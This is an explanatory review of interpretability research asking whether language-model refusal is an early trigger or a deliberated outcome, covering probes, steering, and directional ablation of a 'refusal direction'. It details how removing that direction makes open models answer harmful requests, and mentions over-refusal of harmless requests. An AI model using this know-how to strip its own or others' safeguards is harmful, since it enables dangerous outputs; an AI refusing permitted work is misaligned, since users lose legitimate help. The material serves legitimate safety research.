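# Is refusal in language models an early trigger or a deliberated outcome?

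## What could "early", "late", "shallow" and "deliberate" mean for a refusal?

A refusal is an answer in which a language model declines to do what the user asked. Chat models refuse some requests because answering could do harm, and others because they lack the ability or the request leaves out something essential. They also sometimes refuse harmless requests by mistake, which researchers call over-refusal. Most research on refusal concerns refusals meant to prevent harm, and much of it uses open-weight models. Anyone can download these models and record and alter their internal activity.

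This work has produced two accounts of refusal. In the first, refusal is an early trigger. A simple internal mechanism sets it off before the answer begins, and the apology that follows only carries it out. In the second, refusal is a deliberated outcome that the model reaches over many layers of computation, over many generated words or through written reasoning, and it could have gone the other way. The two accounts are hard to compare because "early", "late", "shallow" and "deliberate" can each refer to several different measurements.

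### How models learn to refuse

Developers first train a base model to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. The model learns to refuse reliably afterwards, in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers, including refusals. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers and a scoring system rewards the good ones.

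*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) traces the effect through twelve released checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. On SORRY-Bench, a test of harmful requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, cut this to 3.0% in the chat version and accounted for nearly all of that version's improvement. Preference optimisation then raised the rate, and the chat version finished at 3.9% after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.6% for the version that reasons in writing before it answers. The two versions were trained on different data, so the gap between them is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning itself.

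A model trained by imitation could learn to refuse a sentence form whatever its content, which would be a crude trigger. The fine-tuning set in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) therefore contains harmless one-sentence requests that begin with words like "Write" or "Explain". Without them, the safety data would pair short task requests almost only with refusals. Reinforcement learning leaves more room for deliberation. For the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), researchers sampled eight responses per prompt from the small model Qwen3-4B, both with written reasoning and without, so the training could in principle shape the reasoning as well as the answer.

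### One request, from prompt to answer

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) includes a request for a defamatory article about a US president. Llama-3 8B Instruct replied that it could not create content that defames anyone. Before the model began its reply, software split the request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and wrapped them in a chat template. The template adds a few fixed tokens after the request to close the user's turn and open the assistant's. These are the control tokens, which Arditi and colleagues call post-instruction tokens.

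Each token enters the model as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes up a stack of layers, 32 of them in this model. At every layer two components add something to the vector. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms what has gathered at that position. With h for the vector and ℓ for the layer:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

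Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it. A layer's depth is its number divided by the total number of layers, so layer 16 of 32 is at half depth.

Through attention, the model can use only the current and earlier tokens when it computes a token's vector. The control tokens come after the whole request, and their wording is fixed, so if their vectors differ between two prompts that are identical except for the request, the difference comes from the request. That makes them a natural place to look for a forming refusal. At the last control token, the model turns the top-layer vector into a probability for every possible next token and picks one. It appends that token, such as the "I" of "I cannot", to the text and runs the whole stack again for the next. A reasoning model does the same, but it writes a reasoning trace, sometimes thousands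 of tokens long, before the first word of its answer.

A refusal can therefore be early or late in two senses, by layer within a single pass and by position in the text across passes. Layer 31 is at or near the end of this model's layers, but at the last control token the model still computes it before producing the first word of the answer.

### Four scales

The same refusal can look early by layer depth and late by position in the text. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), researchers took a direction that marks harmful requests in a multilingual model and added it to the residual stream at layer 10. In a single pass, this made a refusal word more than five times as likely in the prediction read off at layer 10, but the gain faded within about two layers and was gone by the output. When they added the direction at every generated token, refusal came back, with a recovery score of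 0.65. This model detects harm in early layers, but the refusal takes shape over the course of the generated text. An artificially added signal may fade where the model's own would persist, so the experiment is better evidence that repeated addition can produce refusal than that a single pass never could.

Refusals can differ in breadth, meaning how much of what the model represents about a request they depend on. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured this in OLMo-3-7B by comparing refusal with the same model's moral judgements. It copied internal activity between matched requests, restricting the copy to directions that carry moral content. With 16 such directions, the copy reproduced 66% of the full effect on judgement and 24% of the full effect on refusal. The refusal figure had stopped rising well before 16 directions, at about the level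 that a single "harm" direction could account for. The test had only 42 pairs, and a confidence interval for the gap between judgement and refusal included zero, so the gap is less well established than the plateau in the refusal figure. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 79% for judgement and 85% for refusal, which suggests that its refusals draw on moral content about as broadly as its judgements do.

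The remaining scale is how easily refusal can be removed. The best-known result is that an edit along one direction can disable refusal in many open models, but the size of the effect varies considerably. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) studies the Ouro models, which pass each token through the same layers several times. Removing one direction cut refusal of harmful prompts from 95% to 13% in Ouro-1.4B, but only from 98% to 75% in the reasoning version of the same size and from 95% to 89% in a larger reasoning version.

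Writers have used "shallow" for all four scales. The blog post *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell* uses it for layers near the input. The literature on "shallow safety alignment" uses it to mean that safety training mostly changed the first few words of the answer. Reblitz-Richardson uses it for a behaviour that a small edit can remove, and explains that the edit works because the refusal depends on something narrow. These properties may be connected, but we need experiments to establish that and can't infer it from the shared word.

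### What each account predicts

The two accounts predict different commitment points. The commitment point is the layer or token after which changing the evidence about the request no longer changes whether the model refuses. The accounts also predict different results for the other measurements.

| Measurement | Early trigger | Deliberated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Layer depth | Commitment in early or middle layers | Late layers can still change the result |
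| Place in the text | Settled by the control tokens | Open until well into the trace or the answer |
| Breadth | One or two cues, such as apparent harm | Intent, context and likely consequences all count |
| Ease of removal | A small edit is enough | Removal takes changes in many places |
| New reasons in the trace | Little effect | The refusal changes when the reasons change |

Of these predictions, ease of removal is the weakest evidence. The result of even a long deliberation has to reach the output, and an edit at that last step would remove a deliberated refusal as easily as a triggered one. Finding refusal in late layers is also ambiguous, since the model may need many layers to turn a simple cue into words.

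The most direct test of deliberation is whether a refusal responds to reasons. A reasoning trace alone is weak evidence, because a model could settle on refusing and then write a justification. Even if the model stops refusing when researchers alter the trace, the argument may not be the cause. Any new text changes the model's activity, and a reassuring tone might outweigh a harm cue. A fair test would change the reasons while keeping the tone and length of the text the same.

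Real models don't fit neatly into either column. Reblitz-Richardson found that Llama-3.1-8B drew on broad moral content but committed early. GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, seemed to rely mainly on harm, a narrow input, yet supplied reasoning could move its refusals in both directions. The samples were small, though, and the evidence about its input was only correlational. Because the models in that comparison differ in family, size and training, it cannot show whether breadth is related to the timing of commitment. But it does show that we can't infer a model's place on one scale from its place on another.

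### The instruments

Six methods recur in this research. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey all six in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and are frank about the methods' limits.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether a request is harmful, from the model's activations (the vectors at a given layer and token). Researchers often score it by AUROC, which measures how well it ranks one class above the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A high score shows that the activations contain the information but not that the model uses it, and a low score may only mean that the probe was too simple.

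The logit lens applies the model's final output step to a vector from a middle layer, as though the computation stopped there. This gives a ranked list of the words that layer would predict, so researchers can see how "I cannot" moves up the ranking from layer to layer. But middle layers may hold information in a form that the output step cannot decode, so a refusal could be forming even when no refusal words appear in the list.

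Directional ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. For an activation h and a direction r of length 1, the result is h′ = h − (h · r)r. The usual target is the refusal direction, typically the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. If the model stops refusing after ablation, its refusals depended on something along that direction. Continued refusal does not prove that the direction played no role, because the model may have a second way to produce refusals.

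Steering adds a direction instead, h′ = h + αr, where α sets the strength. It can show that a direction can produce refusal, but a large α may do so in a way the model never would on its own. Steering can also increase refusal of harmful and harmless prompts alike. With the Ouro models limited to one loop, adding the refusal direction raised refusal of harmful prompts from 32% to 91% in the smaller reasoning model, with a much smaller rise on harmless ones. In the other two models, it raised both by similar amounts.

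Interchange patching copies activations from one run into a matched run, such as from a harmful request into a similar harmless one, and measures how far the outcome shifts toward that of the first run. On the usual scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the outcome switches completely. Patching has an advantage over steering because the model actually produced the copied activations. The result still depends on which layer and token the researcher chose, and on how closely the two requests match in other respects.

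A sparse autoencoder represents an activation as a combination of a few features, or latents, from a learned dictionary of thousands, and always loses some of the original activation. Many features can be read as concepts. For example, *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) lists one at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B-IT with the description "apologies and expressions of regret". Such descriptions are hypotheses that a researcher still has to test by intervening on the feature.

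### Readable, used and decisive

Information is readable if a probe can recover it. It is used if changing it changes what the model does. It is decisive if changing it alone turns a refusal into an answer, or the reverse, on most requests. Many disputes about where refusal "happens" arise because people treat evidence for one of these properties as evidence for another.

Readable information is common and appears early. In *Question, Then Affirm* (2026), activations from three forms of matched prompts were already separable at layer 1, but the strong link between activations and refusal emerged only in later layers. Using the layer 1 result to date the refusal would place it far too early. Similarly, Ouro models limited to one loop still carry the information that a request is harmful, but at that depth the smaller reasoning model refuses only about a third of harmful prompts, compared with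 98% at full depth.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured how far the information a probe can read from a model overlaps with the information the model uses. They studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model answered "True" or "False" to factual statements under instructions to deceive. They ranked sparse autoencoder latents by how closely each aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. The top latents in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating latents that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, while ablating an equal number that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random ones flipped 1%. The task was not refusal and the answers were single words, but a refusal probe could also pick up information that the model doesn't use.

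Even the shared latents left most answers unchanged, so a component can be used without being decisive. For refusal this difference can be large, with many components contributing and hardly any able to decide the outcome alone. In Reblitz-Richardson's study of OLMo, the attention head that contributed most to refusal accounted for 11.7% of the measured contribution, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), which deals with mistaken refusals of harmless tasks, found that the type of task was readable in early layers, while the refusal came from many attention heads in late layers, with almost no single bottleneck.

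A direction that proves decisive may still be only part of the mechanism. Barez and colleagues use the example of refusal to argue that finding one direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing does not show that this direction is the model's only representation of refusal.

### How studies label an answer as a refusal

All of these experiments need a way to decide whether the model refused. The simplest is to search the answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Arditi and colleagues did this and added a score from Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, because phrase matching doesn't measure whether an answer is coherent or harmful.

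Phrase matching misses refusals that use other words. For *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), two annotators labelled 200 answers from 32 models. A phrase list found only 56% of the refusals, though 93% of the answers it flagged were refusals. A judge model, which is a language model trained or instructed to label answers, found 93% of the refusals, and 87% of the answers it flagged were refusals. Phrase matching can also flag answers that are not refusals, depending on where the phrase appears. In the audit in *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), all 54 answers that opened with a refusal phrase were refusals, and the four wrongly flagged answers were substantive ones with the phrase in the middle.

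The phrase lists do far worse on ordinary text. In *CompOrca*, Glass and Miron (2026) labelled 4.2 million training examples with five passes of a judge model. Of the examples that a widely used phrase list flagged, 81% had been labelled compliant in all five passes. The judge was also inconsistent, as more than half of the examples it flagged in any single pass did not get the same label in all five.

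Judges also tend to call too many answers refusals. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a panel of three judges disagreed with the human majority on five of 50 answers, and in all five the panel labeled the answer a refusal when the humans did not. Some judges may also decline to judge, so *Think Before Refusal* (2025) used phrase matching followed by human review.

Studies define refusal differently. If a model replies that a request is impossible to fulfil, *Refusal-Gated Decoding* counts the reply as a non-refusal, while Glass and Miron generally count it as noncompliance. The guidelines in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) count an answer that stays on topic but leaves out the harmful specifics as a refusal, though matching against a phrase list would probably count it as compliance.

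The choice of label can change the apparent result of an intervention. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* sorts answers into formal refusals, deflections and neither. For one category of prompts, ablating a direction at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT reduced formal refusals from 65% to 40% but raised deflections from 35% to 50%. A count of formal refusals alone would show a fall of 25 points, although 90% of answers still avoided the request.

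Labels can also favour one account of timing over the other. Many patching experiments, including those in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), measure the difference in score between the most likely refusal token and the most likely compliant token instead of labelling the full answer. When taken at the start of the answer, this measurement is quick and precise, but it cannot detect when a model apologises and then helps, or starts to help and then stops. For reasoning models, the judge in *Refusal Steering* (2025) receives only the final answer, not the reasoning trace, so it gives the same label whether the model argued for refusing from the first line of the trace or was heading towards an answer until the last.

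## Does a single direction switch refusal on and off?

The best-known evidence that refusal is a simple trigger comes from Arditi and colleagues. In each of 13 open chat models, they found one direction in the residual stream that turned refusal off when removed and on when added. Later studies have reproduced the effect in many models, but some have found several such directions in one model, and the method has not worked well on at least one model. The experiment is also limited evidence about timing, because the researchers removed the direction at every layer and every token at once.

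### The idea of a bottleneck

This work began as a search for a circuit, a set of individual components that together produce refusal. In *Refusal mechanisms*, Arditi and Obeso (2023) gave Llama-2 7B Chat pairs of requests that differed only in the object the user wanted to make, such as a pie or a weapon. They copied the outputs of six attention heads at one control token from harmful requests into harmless ones. At normal strength, the model warned about harmful ingredients but then helped with the pie. At double strength, it refused outright, and it declined to explain how to make a teddy bear, saying this would create a living being.

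In the reverse test, the researchers removed the same heads on harmful requests, or replaced their outputs with those from harmless requests, and the model still refused. The six heads were enough to start a refusal, but the model could also refuse without them.

The group then switched from looking for components to looking for a feature that many components might share. Their blog post *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, which previewed the paper in April 2024, proposes that many kinds of harmful request lead to the same intermediate feature, and that the model writes a refusal once that feature is present. The feature would then be a bottleneck for refusal, so erasing it should block refusal, and injecting it into a harmless request should cause refusal.

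### How to find, remove and add the direction

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless training prompts. They recorded the activations at every layer ℓ and every control token i, averaged them within each group and took the difference:

d(i, ℓ) = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

This is the difference-in-means method. The vector d has a direction and a length, and dividing it by its length gives a unit vector r. The researchers used this r for directional ablation of each activation x:

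x′ = x − r(r · x)

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and x = (5, 0). The dot product r · x is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3, so the part of x along r is 3r = (1.8, 2.4). Subtracting it gives x′ = (3.2, −2.4). The dot product r · x′ is 0, so x′ has no component along r. Both coordinates of x changed because both coordinates of r are nonzero.

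To induce refusal, the researchers added the whole difference vector:

x′ = x + d

If d were (1.8, 2.4) in the example, adding it would change x to (6.8, 2.4) and raise x's extent along r from 3 to 6. The size of this push equals the average gap between harmful and harmless prompts.

The method gives one candidate for each pair of layer and control token, or 160 for Llama-3 8B, which has 32 layers and five control tokens. To choose among them, the researchers used 32 more harmful and 32 more harmless prompts and measured the log-odds that the model's first word would open a refusal. They kept a candidate only if it came from the first 80% of the layers, adding it raised the average log-odds on harmless prompts above zero, and ablating it barely changed the model's predictions on those prompts. Of those, they chose the one whose ablation made refusal of harmful prompts least likely.

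The depth limit excludes directions near the output, which may simply correspond to a word such as "I". Removing such a direction would stop the model from writing its usual opening without affecting whatever led to the refusal. A check on Llama-3 8B also suggests that the model had not simply lost the ability to write refusals. With the direction removed, it could still write out a standard refusal sentence when a user asked it to repeat one.

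### How well the switch works

The 13 models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families and ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues tested each on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, all new. The unaltered models refused nearly all the harmful prompts, and removing the direction cut refusals in all 13. In Llama-3 8B, the share of answers containing a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that a safety classifier rated safe fell from 97% to 15%.

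Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that yoga could be dangerous. The strength of the effect varied by model. On the validation prompts, adding the direction brought the average log-odds of refusal to 6.9 in Gemma 7B but only to 0.1 in Llama-3 70B, which is close to even odds.

Ablation lowered scores on general benchmarks by less than 1% on average, though Qwen 7B lost 6.3 points on a test of school mathematics. But every model lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. One question asks why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The normal Llama-3 8B disputed the premise, while the ablated version gave reasons for the cover-up. So the direction seems to affect how a model handles dubious premises as well as whether it refuses.

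Subtracting d also stops refusals, but it is a worse measurement. Activations on harmless prompts have little along r to remove, so ablation barely changes them, whereas subtraction moves them outside their usual range. When Arditi and colleagues measured how badly Llama-3 8B predicted its own normal answers to harmless prompts, the error was 0.195 with no intervention, 0.213 with ablation and 0.441 with subtraction.

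Ablation also assumes that zero is the neutral value along r. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that it need not be. If harmless prompts normally had a value of 1 along r in the example above, the neutral version of x would be (3.8, −1.6), and ablation would overshoot it. Some models produce nonsense under methods that ignore this offset, but can be steered successfully with a version that accounts for it. A failed ablation can therefore mean that the researcher chose the wrong zero point.

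### Where it fails

The clearest exception so far is GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model. Reblitz-Richardson estimated a refusal direction at the end of the prompt and ablated it on a varied set of new requests. This turned only 4% of refusals into coherent answers. Ablating a direction taken from the last token of the reasoning trace changed none. A third direction, averaged over the whole trace, removed 88% of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that no single direction is a bottleneck in this model. That may be right, but the test covered only three estimates, and a better search might find a direction that works. The reasoning versions of the Ouro models also kept most of their refusals after ablation, so GPT-OSS-20B may not be the only exception.

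The effect also occurs outside the transformer design that the 13 models share. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) mapped a transformer's refusal direction into Falcon-Mamba, a model without attention, and found that it controlled refusal there too. However, the original experiment covered only requests that could do harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports, for eleven categories, that refusals for other reasons have partly different directions. Still, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* that refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety share a large common component.

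### What the direction represents

The "refusal direction" is named for its effect on the model's behavior. Arditi and colleagues warn that it may represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple meaning. Their method could not distinguish these possibilities. The models refused nearly all the harmful prompts and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so the difference in means between the two groups reflects both harmfulness and refusal. Other experiments suggest that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions.

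Some evidence favours the harm reading. When Gemma 7B refused under steering, it gave danger or illegality as its reason, even when asked for a list of verbs. Arditi and colleagues also took the direction from four chat models and compared it with the activations of their base models, which have had no training in refusal. It was strongly present on harmful prompts and weak on harmless ones, much as in the chat models. Something close to the direction therefore existed before the model learned to refuse, and later training seems to have connected refusal to it.

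The vector may also pick up differences that have nothing to do with harm. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, tested models that add a speech front end to a text model. Their harmful prompts were natural commands, and their harmless ones came from templates on the same topics. They scored refusal by comparing typical refusal openings with typical compliant ones at the first word. Removing the direction computed from these prompts at layer 16 of Qwen2.5-Omni lowered the score by 7.10 points, but the drop was 1.79 when they recomputed the direction with naturally worded harmless prompts. Much of the original effect may have come from the form of the prompts. Arditi and colleagues drew their harmful prompts from safety benchmarks and their harmless ones from a general set of instructions, so their two sets also differed in topic.

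### One direction or many?

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for further refusal directions in seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 families. They used gradient descent rather than averaging activations. Starting from a random vector, they adjusted it until ablating it made the model answer harmful prompts without changing its answers to harmless ones, and adding it made the model refuse harmless prompts.

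The optimised directions controlled refusal about as well as the difference in means, with fewer side effects. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the difference in means lowered the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating the optimised direction lowered it to 56.7. Part of the larger drop therefore came from how researchers had estimated the direction rather than from removing refusal itself.

They then looked for whole regions of directions. A concept cone is the set of all combinations

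λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the vectors b are at right angles to one another and no λ is negative. In two dimensions, with b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the upper-right quarter of the plane. Negative weights are excluded because they would reverse a direction's effect. To count as a refusal cone, every direction inside it has to control refusal, and the researchers checked this by sampling 256 directions from each one. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. But as they added dimensions, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, especially in the smaller models.

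Directions close to r would be expected to work too, since they overlap with it. The edges of these cones are at right angles to each other, but that doesn't prove they act through separate mechanisms, because two such directions can still act through one. Suppose that only the first coordinate of an activation affects refusal. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, yet adding either one raises the first coordinate by 1.

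Ablating one direction can also affect another at right angles to it in later layers. In the earlier example, v = (0.8, −0.6) is at right angles to r. Removing v from x = (5, 0) leaves (1.8, 2.4), which still extends 3 units along r, as x did. But the next layer receives a different vector and may write a different amount along r. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction at right angles to the difference in means and ablated each of the two in turn on 128 harmful prompts. Ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

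They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if ablating either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity to the other unchanged at every layer. Cosine similarity measures how closely an activation points along a direction, regardless of the activation's length. The researchers then searched for directions that were independent of the difference in means and of each other, adding a penalty for changes in cosine similarity over the first 90% of layers.

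They found several independent directions that still controlled refusal much better than random vectors, though each new one tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together removed more refusals, and ablating four or more removed more than ablating the difference-in-means vector alone. Ablating several difference-in-means vectors from different layers did not produce a similar gain. This additive effect is the best evidence that the independent directions contribute to refusal in different ways.

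It does not quite establish separate mechanisms, because two directions could have no effect on each other and still feed into the same later step. The search was also biased, because Wollschläger and colleagues generated the target answers and refusals by ablating or adding the difference-in-means direction. Every new direction was thus trained to reproduce the original direction's effects. The researchers acknowledge that using the same targets throughout may have limited how distinct the directions could be.

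Other work suggests that some directions affect refusal much more than others. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), researchers extracted five refusal directions in order of importance and found that ablation was much less effective when they left out the first. When they steered Qwen3 8B on harmless prompts, the first direction reliably induced refusal. The second induced refusal on some prompts but soon produced garbage, and the fifth never induced refusal. They could not say whether these differences came from the model or from a mistake in their implementation.

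Counting directions is also an unreliable way to count mechanisms, for a mathematical reason. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) approximate the effect of adding a small vector αv as a change of αJv in the output, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to changes in the activation. If another vector u has no effect on the output (Ju = 0), then v and v + u steer the model identically. A model with many such vectors u has infinitely many equivalent steering directions, and we cannot tell from behaviour alone which of them the model uses. Their experiments on five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, fit this argument but did not include refusal. In one case, two vectors more than 90 degrees apart had nearly the same effect, but this could also happen if neither had much effect.

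The number of directions is weak evidence about whether refusal is an early trigger or a deliberated outcome. A model could set five directions early and automatically, or set one at the end of a long computation.

### Why a bottleneck does not locate the decision

The layer from which Arditi and colleagues selected the direction is probably not the layer that determines whether the model refuses. They counted layers from zero and recorded activations at the start of each one, so when they chose layer 12 out of 32, 12 layers had already run.

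| Chat model | Chosen layer / total | Depth | Control token, counted from the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | 15 / 24 | 63% | last |
| Qwen 7B | 17 / 32 | 53% | last |
| Qwen 14B | 23 / 40 | 58% | last |
| Qwen 72B | 62 / 80 | 78% | last |
| Yi 6B | 20 / 32 | 63% | fifth |
| Yi 34B | 37 / 60 | 62% | last |
| Gemma 2B | 10 / 18 | 56% | second |
| Gemma 7B | 14 / 28 | 50% | last |
| Llama-2 7B | 14 / 32 | 44% | last |
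| Llama-2 13B | 26 / 40 | 65% | last |
| Llama-2 70B | 21 / 80 | 26% | last |
| Llama-3 8B | 12 / 32 | 38% | fifth |
| Llama-3 70B | 25 / 80 | 31% | fifth |

The layer that the direction comes from ranges from about a quarter of the way through Llama-2 70B to more than three quarters of the way through Qwen 72B. Within the Llama-2 family, it is at 65% depth in the 13B model and 26% in the 70B model. Models may really differ this much, but the selection rules also affected the result. In Qwen 72B, the chosen layer was one before the last layer allowed by the depth limit, so a layer beyond the limit might have scored better. In Qwen2.5 7B, a newer model, Wollschläger and colleagues found that only one combination of layer and token passed the rules. The chosen layer is where a usable vector was easiest to extract, and a model may have formed its refusal earlier or later.

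Arditi and colleagues also limited their search by position, to the control tokens between the request and the answer. They could not have found a direction within the request or the answer, so their result cannot show that refusal forms between the two.

Ablation removes the direction at every layer and every token, including each token of the answer as the model writes it. It would therefore disable refusal both in a model that decides whether to refuse before the first token of the answer and in one that reconsiders at every token, if both represent the decision along the same direction. Addition acts at only one layer, but it also continues through every token of the answer, so it can't show whether the signal needs to appear only once or the model has to keep renewing it.

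In general, changing a model's behaviour by intervening in one place is weak evidence that the behaviour is located there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) makes this point about where models store facts. A change in behaviour does not show that the intervention had to be made there, or that this was the best place for it, though researchers often treat the change as confirmation that they have found the right place.

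Foo and Lee came closer to testing location by ablating each layer's own direction, one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-Omni, which has 28 layers, the refusal score on harmful prompts averaged 6.85 before any intervention. Ablation lowered the score by 0.10 at layer 8, by 7.10 at layer 16 and by 9.19 at layer 17, and the effect was still about half its maximum at layer 26. Ablating random directions had almost no effect. The refusal score depends most on a band of middle and late layers, even though harmful and harmless prompts could be told apart almost perfectly at layer 8.

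However, the score at the first word did not always predict the answer. Ablation lowered the score by 5.6 to 7.7 points across four models, but 75% of refusals became harmful answers in Qwen2.5-Omni, 49% in Voxtral, 10% in Ultravox and none in DeSTA. Ultravox and DeSTA started from higher scores, which may explain part of the difference.

Foo and Lee say that their method finds where the score depends on the direction, "not where refusal is computed". When they ablated layers 8 to 15 together, the score fell by 6.01 points. Ablating layer 15 alone has a large effect, which may account for much of the drop. But when researchers ablate the direction in one early layer, the following layers may also restore it, so an early layer could contribute to refusal and still show almost no effect when ablated alone.

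## At which layer does a refusal form?

Researchers locate a refusal by layer in three ways. At a reading layer, a probe can detect from the activations that a request is harmful or that the model will refuse it. At an intervention layer, changing the computation changes whether the model refuses. At a wording layer, a refusing word such as "sorry" becomes the model's top prediction. These layers can be far apart in the same model. Probes can usually detect harm within the first few layers, and refusing words become the top prediction near the end. Interventions have changed refusals at many depths in between, so it is much harder to locate where the model decides to refuse.

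### When harm and refusal become readable

In *Refusal Before Decoding*, Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe at every layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (28 layers), Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B (36 layers) and Qwen-3.6-27B (64 layers). Each probe classified requests as refusable or harmless from the activation at the last token of the prompt. To keep the probes from relying on differences in style, the researchers had a language model write harmless requests in the style of harmful ones, and vice versa. They also grouped similar prompts so that near-copies would not end up in both the training and test data.

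The probes were 88% to 89% accurate after a single layer, compared with about 50% for guessing. They passed 95% at layer 4 in the 3B model, layer 8 in the 4B model and layer 6 in the 27B model, then levelled off at about 99%. The best layers in the first half of each model were 10 of 28, 17 of 36 and 32 of 64, but these peaks mean little. In the 27B model, for example, every layer from 28 to 64 scored between 98.8% and 99.6%, a difference of about a dozen prompts in a test set of roughly 1,500.

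These probes classified types of request, not the model's own replies. Collu and colleagues removed prompts that an aligned model did not refuse, but they note that one model may answer what another refuses. Their result is therefore better evidence of the layer at which harmfulness becomes detectable than of the layer at which a refusal forms.

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* measures refusal more directly. For each of seven models, the researchers labelled 1,000 of the model's own answers and trained a probe to predict, from the last token of the prompt, whether the model would refuse. AUROC was between 0.992 and 0.996 for all seven, so refusal was almost fully predictable before the first word of the answer. The best layers were later than those in Collu and colleagues' study: 22 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and 24 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Refusal may therefore become readable later than harm, but if accuracy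 varies as little across layers here as in their study, the choice of layer could be close to arbitrary.

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) had already found, in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, that harm is readable in early layers. They trained simple classifiers on five model families to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and accuracy exceeded 95% after the first few layers. The classifiers did about as well on base models, which suggests that models learn to distinguish harmful requests before any safety training. However, the harmful prompts came from benchmarks, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the harmless ones, so the classifiers may have relied partly on style. This is less of a worry because Collu and colleagues found that harm was still readable in early layers after they mixed the styles.

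*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) seems to disagree, concluding that the lower layers cannot identify malicious content. It compares the cosine similarity of two harmless prompts with that of a harmless and a harmful prompt, and the two similarities begin to differ only in the middle layers. But cosine similarity depends on the whole activation, so a difference along a few directions hardly changes it, while a probe is trained to find such directions. The two results are compatible if harmful content changes the activations slightly in the early layers and much more from the middle layers on.

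### When an intervention still changes the answer

Models that can skip layers can be used to test what each layer contributes. In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) studied FlexiDepth, a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that saves computation by skipping some of layers 17 to 32 for some tokens. Skipping also makes the model less safe. On WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial requests, the original model gave harmful answers 8% of the time and FlexiDepth 42%.

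Li and Harris first checked whether the model still encoded harm. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.946 at layer 16, just before the first layer that FlexiDepth can skip. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, a probe at layer 20 classed the prompt as harmful but the model still gave a harmful answer, so information about harm was present but did not lead to a refusal.

They then switched single later layers on or off while the model processed the prompt. One prompt asked for a fake news report, and the probe at layer 16 classed it as clearly harmful. The model refused when layer 21 ran and complied when it was skipped. For another prompt, running layer 20 turned a harmful answer into a refusal. Such reversals were rare. Across all the prompt-layer pairs they tested, skipping a layer turned six refusals into harmful answers and running one turned one harmful answer into a refusal, while 170 refusals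 did not change. A single late layer can therefore determine whether the model refuses, but the great majority of these refusals did not depend on one. Skipping a layer also removes everything else the layer computes, so some of the six reversals may reflect general damage to the model.

Which layers run matters more than how many. In a further test, FlexiDepth gave harmful answers to 50.0% of prompts. Restoring only layer 18 or only layer 20 during prompt processing cut this to 21.9%, restoring layer 23 cut it to 46.9%, and restoring layer 32 had no effect. Restoring layer 18 only while the model wrote its answer also had no effect. These figures are all multiples of 1/32, so the sample may have been as small as 32 prompts.

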